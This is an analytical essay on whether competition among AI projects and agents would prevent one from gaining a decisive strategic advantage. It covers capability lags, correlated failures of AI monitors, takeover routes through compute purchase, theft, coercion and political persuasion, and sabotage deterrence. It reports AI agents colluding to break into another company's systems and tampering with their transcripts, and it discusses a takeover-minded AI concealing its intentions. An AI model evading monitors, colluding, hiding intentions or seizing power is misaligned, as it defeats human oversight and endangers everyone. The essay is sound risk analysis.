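- **With cliffs.** Even if everyone has shared everything so far, the next discovery may let whoever makes it take over.

Expecting war can bring it about only if progress is steep, because only then does a decision to stop sharing change who wins. Yudkowsky thought AI progress did have abrupt, steep stretches. He added that a participant might leave a sharing agreement, keep watching what the others publish, and add private advances of its own. This is a serious problem for any voluntary agreement, since the participant in the lead may have the most to gain from leaving.

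AI systems could keep trading with one another but stop trading with people. Comparative advantage implies that even a partner who is worse at everything has something worth trading, but Yudkowsky pointed out that explaining a job and checking the result also take time and effort. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person won't spend what feels like a year explaining an idea in return for a slow answer that is probably wrong.

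Yudkowsky also doubted that a lasting balance would be good, because agents that can attack one another have to put a lot of resources into defence, and nobody can stop one of them from torturing minds on its own computers. If no AI could take over quickly, he would have preferred a central authority under something like majority control.

### Intelligence that grows like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further than Hanson in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, March 2026), calling the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy turned it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand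 their role in the economy, but the whole system could do more than he could.

They find the same pattern inside AI. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, contained debates between perspectives that questioned and corrected one another. The researchers then prompted and strengthened these debates, and concluded that the debates cause the models' advantage on hard problems. Models' reasoning also came to include more of this debate when training rewarded only correct answers.

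Evans and colleagues expect AI to become more powerful through growing societies of people and AI agents, and they compare this growth in intelligence to the growth of a city. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results.

The evidence that variety improves reasoning doesn't show that power will stay divided. Every voice in DeepSeek-R1's debates belongs to one model working on one answer. A company could likewise own a large population of agents and direct them all towards its own goals. Human intelligence also grew socially, and human societies still came to dominate every other species. An intelligence explosion could therefore be as social as predicted and still produce a single winner.

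Their proposals for institutions are more relevant to balance. They want AI systems with different values and official roles to check one another, as branches of government do. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by the executive's AI. But an auditor must be able to understand what it audits. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks on power work only "while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

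### How close are the rivals now?

In October, the leading closed developers, whose models customers can use but not download, were close together. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For open-weight models earlier in 2026, Epoch AI found that a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was about six weeks behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the October leaders, or about two and a half months of progress at the same rate.

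Most published estimates compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

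| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, 3 December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, same date (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, recent open models | 4 to 7 months |
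| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

These figures suggest that followers can reach a leader's public level within months, but they don't show that the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then fell, but Epoch AI's estimate for general capability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day until it reached 93.

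The true gap may be larger. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own at once, a public lag of three months means the follower is six months behind. If both hold their models back equally long, the public lag is accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use internally the AI systems that matter most for AI research, so outsiders may not see the most important gap.

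Public test questions can also end up in training data, or developers can tune their models to them. This could explain why open models look about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more cautious about open models than the smallest estimates of their lag would suggest. It found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but still judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

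Two companies with equally good models may also have very different power. If one has seven times the compute, it can run about seven times as many copies, or many more experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander says that when he criticised OpenAI's plan to be open, he pictured AI as algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a leading laboratory. He now thinks people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. That makes open models less dangerous than he feared, but also less useful to weaker parties trying to keep up.

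A three-month lag covers more progress when AI is improving faster, so the gap in capability can widen even if the lag stays the same.

### Time to react

Rivals strong enough to stop a leader still have to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Forethought illustrates how little time they might have by imagining the past century's changes squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

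If people and institutions sped up equally, the crisis would just happen faster, but people still need time to think, sleep and persuade one another. Forethought compares the accelerated decade to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could save some of that time, and governments could save more by agreeing on responses in advance.

Alexander is more hopeful about dangers that cause small disasters before large ones. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it 1,000 times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments before a huge one is possible. Going from twice to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings, which is four and a half years if each takes six months, but only nine months if each takes one month. Attacks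 are rare, so nine months might pass without one to alarm governments. Alexander acknowledges this risk, although he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

He doesn't apply this argument to a superintelligent AI that plans to take over, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it expected to win.

### When attack outruns defence

Equal strength protects people only if the defender can use it in time. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

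If infections double every four days and nothing slows them, one case becomes about 33 million in 100 days. Even if an AI designed a perfect vaccine in the first hour, people would have to make and deliver hundreds of millions of doses before infections reached that level. A second AI of equal ability couldn't eliminate the time this takes through more computation. Before an attack, governments could build factories to speed up production, and stockpile masks and improve ventilation to slow the spread.

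In a field like this, more agents can mean more danger. If 100 independent groups can each release a deadly pathogen, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The other 99 may be strong enough to punish the attacker, but that doesn't help the people already infected. The threat of punishment also won't deter a group that expects to stay anonymous or doesn't care whether it survives.

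Cybersecurity looks more balanced, because attackers and defenders both work mostly with software. Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace with each other. But defence can still fall behind when developers publish the corrected code for a browser before users receive the update, because attackers can study the correction to find the flaw. In Epoch AI's test, described in *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a later open model from Z.ai, used such corrections to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use the browser. As with a vaccine, the defenders developed the fixes in time but took too long to deliver them.

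Developers could shorten this delay by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them. They can't rely on open models to refuse hacking requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a safety evaluation, and anyone who downloads a model that does refuse can retrain it to comply.

Defenders have coped so far, but with difficulty. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", when researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software. Emergency teams were under strain, but he took the growing number of people and amount of money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working. He expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. Closed models are six or seven months ahead of open ones,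 so defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers get comparable open models. This lead helps only if companies give defenders access and people install the fixes.

### Guards that fail together

Many agents provide safety only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose ten AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, all ten miss only one attack in ten billion. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they all miss the same 10% of attacks, and using ten monitors catches no more than using one.

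Copies may also cooperate when they are supposed to check one another. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in supposed isolation from one another worked together to break into another company's systems. *Paths to singleton* treats all agents with the same goals as a single agent, assuming they will coordinate well enough.

This is a problem for the institutions that Evans and colleagues propose. They compare agent institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined no matter who fills them. But if the same model fills all three, an argument that fools the attorney will probably fool the judge and jury too. Separate instructions may make the copies behave differently without removing the weaknesses they all acquired in training.

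Using models from several companies should help, but perhaps less than it seems. The companies use similar designs, train their models on much of the same human writing and copy one another's methods. Hanson valued this sharing because it keeps competitors close in strength, but it also makes their systems more alike. Researchers could measure how independent the systems remain by testing monitors from different companies on the same hidden attacks and counting how many attacks every monitor misses.

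## Could one agent pull away before resources stopped it?

Two projects can stay the same number of months apart while the gap in capability between them grows enormously. Resource limits should eventually stop the leader from improving and let the follower catch up, but the leader could do harm before then.

### Two projects, three months apart

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose two companies have equal numbers of chips, and one reaches every level of software quality three months after the other. If both double their software quality every 4.5 months, three months is two thirds of a doubling, so the leader's software stays about 1.6 times as good as the other's for as long as both keep up that rate.

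Now suppose that progress accelerates as in the growth equation, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and λ − β at 0.39. If the leader starts at 1 and t counts months, its software quality is:

A(t) = (1 − t/19)^(−1/0.39)

The follower's is A(t − 3), and the gap widens:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 times |
| 17 | 321 | 31 | 10 times |
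| 17.7 | 1,000 | 46 | 22 times |

Suppose also that software can't improve beyond 1,000 times its starting level. The leader reaches this ceiling in month 17.7 and stops improving, while the follower keeps accelerating. The gap falls to a factor of 11 after one month and about 4 after two, and the follower catches up after three.

With a ceiling at a million times the starting level, the leader would reach at most about 9,500 times the follower's level. With a ceiling at ten times the starting level, it would reach at most 2.3 times the follower's level. In every case the follower catches up three months after the leader stops. A ceiling limits the size and duration of a lead but doesn't prevent one.

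The formula exaggerates the gap near the end because it lets doubling times shrink without limit. If companies need at least a month to double their software quality, a company with a three-month lead is never more than three doublings, or 8 times, ahead. The leader would also slow down as it approached a real ceiling. Even so, Ord warns that self-improving AI makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

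### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage needs only a temporary lead:

1. One project builds a superintelligence months before anyone else.
2. During those months, nothing else in the world can match it.
3. The project, or the AI itself, uses the time to stop its rivals from finishing.
4. Nobody is left to catch up, so the lead becomes permanent and its holder can set up a singleton.

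According to a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, a few months may be enough for this. In the illustration, the leader would have to finish the third step by month 20.7.

A government might hold back even if it could act. In Katja Grace's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader imagined that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI that cared about the very distant future and didn't mind risk might accept it.

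The readers' favourite precedent was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men each time defeated a state of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, carried diseases to which the population had no immunity, and recruited many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The conquests show that a small group can win by recruiting allies, but they are poor evidence that better technology alone would have been enough.

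### Could a soft take-off give one too?

Many people assume that a decisive advantage requires a hard take-off. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it doesn't:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
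2. Christiano expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology projects.
4. Leaks and spying won't speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.
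5. A project could therefore keep its lead for long enough. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because a technological lead is worth less without an economy to support it. A German army sent from 1939 back to 1910, for example, would have had nobody to supply its fuel and spare parts.

Kokotajlo later found a worse mistake in the fifth step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 30 ideas that its rivals lack is three months ahead if the rivals find 10 ideas a month, but only nine days ahead if they find 100 a month.

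He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart, just as the two companies in the illustration stay three months apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks quickly.

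Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely if the take-off is spread across many projects. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably gain one. Automation could raise that share, since AI agents inside a company can make discoveries that nobody publishes. Open models currently catch up with the best closed ones within months, which suggests that much of what companies learn still spreads.

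### Why better software is not the same as power

The leader owns only some of the world's chips. Suppose it has 10% of them, and the owners of the other 90% all run software as good as the follower's.

| Software gap | Leader's share of the world's effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 22% |
| 10 times | 53% |
| 22 times | 71% |

The leader outdoes everyone else combined once the gap is more than 9-fold. In the illustration, this lasts a little over two months, from month 16.8 to month 19. A company with 1% of the chips would need a 99-fold gap and would never reach it below a ceiling of 1,000.

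Effective compute also overstates strength. A company whose software is 22 times as efficient can run 22 times as many copies of its AI, but if no copy can get through a rival's defences, extra copies may not help.

Acting in the world also takes time. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does seven and a half years of thinking in three months, but a chip factory still takes more than a year to build. Plans that need only computers and people's cooperation therefore fit into a three-month lead far better than plans that need new factories or weapons.

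### Buying, stealing and coercing

When the followers' software catches up, the leader keeps whatever else it gained in the meantime. If it has raised its share of the world's chips from 10% to 60%, it stays stronger than everyone else combined, even without a software advantage.

The legal way to get more computing power is to buy or rent chips, as AI companies already do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A leader with better AI could earn more from each chip than its rivals and so outbid them, but chips under long contracts to others would not be for sale.

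In Grace's discussion, Christiano doubted that any company could grow large enough. Even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. With a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Companies now start from a much higher base. If Anthropic's agreements ran for five years, they would come to about $100 billion a year, and a hundredfold gain from there would match a 10,000-fold gain from $1 billion.

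Christiano thought a sudden change in what is valuable was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%. That requires nearly everyone else to be surprised, but the sums investors now spend on AI suggest that many already expect such a change.

An agent would pull away faster by stealing resources than by producing them. Christiano expected governments to seize the assets of a company that became economically dominant, because AI seemed better suited to production than to war. One reader answered that a project need not outgrow the world economy if it can steal faster than the economy grows. *Paths to singleton* adds that if switching from trade to fighting is hard, a weaker AI that specialises in conflict could rob a stronger one that has neglected its defences, so the agent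 that pulls away may not be the one with the best software.

AI agents have already broken into another company's systems, in the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents took part, coordinated over a makeshift message board, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Keeping control of a stolen data centre is much harder than breaking in, because its owner can cut the power.

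Coercion could work through weapons or through politics. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage. The lower would let a state subdue others without disabling their nuclear deterrent, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. The higher, which they call a strategic monopoly, would also let it escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine or shooting down every missile. A state with a three-month lead might have time to build a cyberweapon, but a missile shield would take far longer.

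A company that can influence its government does not need to fight it. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI had taken over the company. Chan and colleagues similarly worry about AI that targets a few key decision-makers, and about governments that automate their work, since anyone seizing power would then need fewer people to cooperate. Because persuasion needs no factories, it is the easiest route to complete during a short lead, and it is also the hardest for rivals to detect.

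### Which loop favours whom?

A lead matters more when everyone is growing faster. If everyone has the same doubling time, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead time / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Gap from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

Software might one day double every month, while an economy run by robots would take about a year to double with existing methods. A three-month lead would therefore be a large advantage in software but a very small one in factories, where the size of the starting base matters more.

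Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by asking who owns what each kind of explosion needs.

| What drives the explosion | Countries most likely to take part | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | United States | Owners of AI chips and algorithms |
| Software and chip design | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | Those owners and the chip supply chain |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Also countries with strong industry and looser rules, such as China and the Gulf states | Companies across the industrial base |

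No single company owns all the mines, machine tools, power stations and factories needed to make chips. Their owners would have to work together, and any of them could refuse.

If a software explosion stopped at a thousandfold gain, the leader's software lead would last only three months after it reached that ceiling. The followers would catch up long before a new factory produced any chips. To benefit, the leader would have to use those three months to secure ownership or long contracts, which a government could still cancel.

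### Copying and pooling chips

A follower gains less from copying as it catches up with the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. Each month, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and must close the rest of the gap with its own slower research. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

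The follower in the illustration needed only three months because it did all its own research. If it had depended on copying as heavily as the country in Gan's model, it might have needed six. A leader can extend this time by guarding its secrets. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months to Gan's 12, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3.

Followers could also pool their chips. If the illustration included a third company identical to the follower, the two could merge. If doubling the number of chips doubles the speed of research, they can reach the ceiling before the leader as long as they merge before month 14.7, when the leader is about four times ahead. If coordination problems mean that twice the chips make research only 41% faster, they have to merge by month 10.5, when the leader is only 2.2 times ahead and the gap may not look alarming.

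Kokotajlo doubted that such coalitions would form easily. He thought AI progress came from a few talented people talking face to face, which companies can't share as easily as they trade goods. This difficulty matters less if AI does the research, since one company's agents can read another's code and records at once. His stronger reply is that a successful coalition is another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

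### Threatening sabotage

States can also sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would wait while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Each power would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and would hold back from making its own bid because it expected the same response. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

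The attacks they describe escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil training runs, which often go wrong anyway.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Data centres are hard to defend. None above ground can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They also propose that states place large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

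*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this balance is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Those programmes needed special materials and equipment, and years of work, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion could take place in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. In the illustration, the leader goes from 2.5 to 22 times ahead in under six months. A rival that waited until the leader was 10 times ahead would have about three weeks left before the peak.

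Better defences could make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that covert sabotage may stop working if AI improves surveillance and projects become very resistant to hacking. States could then threaten only missile attacks, which would be a highly unstable arrangement. This objection is strong because the leader has the best AI for securing its own computers.

The side that expects to lose may also strike first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on course for superintelligence three months before China. China would have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. People have considered preventive attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered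 crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Chan and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance whether and how they would deter a rival, and to rehearse their plans in war games.

MAIM also does nothing about rivalry inside a country. One AI company can't lawfully attack another's data centres, so it has to rely on its government to intervene.

### Agreeing to slow down

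In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research can catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front. The basic obstacle, according to *Who Can Say No?*, is that each company can slow only itself, and one that pauses alone could lose its place without making the world safer.

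Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety knowledge raises them by 10%. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 10% a year.

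That doesn't guarantee that they will pace. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing by both is no longer stable and pacing is. In between, either can happen, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because the longer a firm can hide a new model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Outside monitoring of internal models would therefore support restraint even without a speed limit.

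Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. Three racing companies would take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at everything. Under a common rule that served all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. A racing company gets the full benefit of arriving first but counts only its own part of the losses its speed may cause. In Gan's main case, the contest to be first explains most of the difference.

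The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how the incentives work and can't tell us how large the danger is. Some of its results bear directly on the hope that many agents will keep one another safe:

- Adding companies strengthens each one's incentive to race, and total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.
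- If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.
- If every company published its discoveries at once, all would slow to the common pace, because nobody could get ahead. Real releases come late and also help foreign rivals.
- Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

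A country that slows its own companies also has to consider whether other countries will catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan asks whether a regulator could hold the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1% without delaying development by more than that year. To do so, safety research would have to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. If this research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes, no policy can meet both limits. Nobody has measured how productive it is.

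Restraint by one country can even backfire. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a domestic risk limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader late in the take-off, when a racing rival can catch up, so the worldwide chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%.

If both countries pause for two years and continue safety research, the worldwide risk falls to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by intervening against the other's AI. If the second country instead completes its own, less careful programme, the risk stays at 79%. The model's safest outcomes therefore depend on the winner having something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

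Such a pause also gets harder to keep over time. Chips accumulate even though research has stopped, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted could catch up. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need only 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The other side then has less time to detect the cheating and respond, so it has to monitor more closely. Under the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, monitoring is no longer worthwhile after about 19 months.

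A follower catches up soonest when it is evenly matched with the leader. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Being closely matched makes a decisive lead less likely, but in this case it also makes an agreement to stop racing harder to sustain.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a pause in AI 2040, a plan that Lawfare discussed with him on its podcast. The United States and China would open their AI research to each other so that neither had reason to race, then pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps a pause workable for nearly 32 months, and a commitment by both countries to do equal safety research keeps it workable for about 25, both well short of five years. Growing compute shortens the response time in the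 model, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would prevent this.
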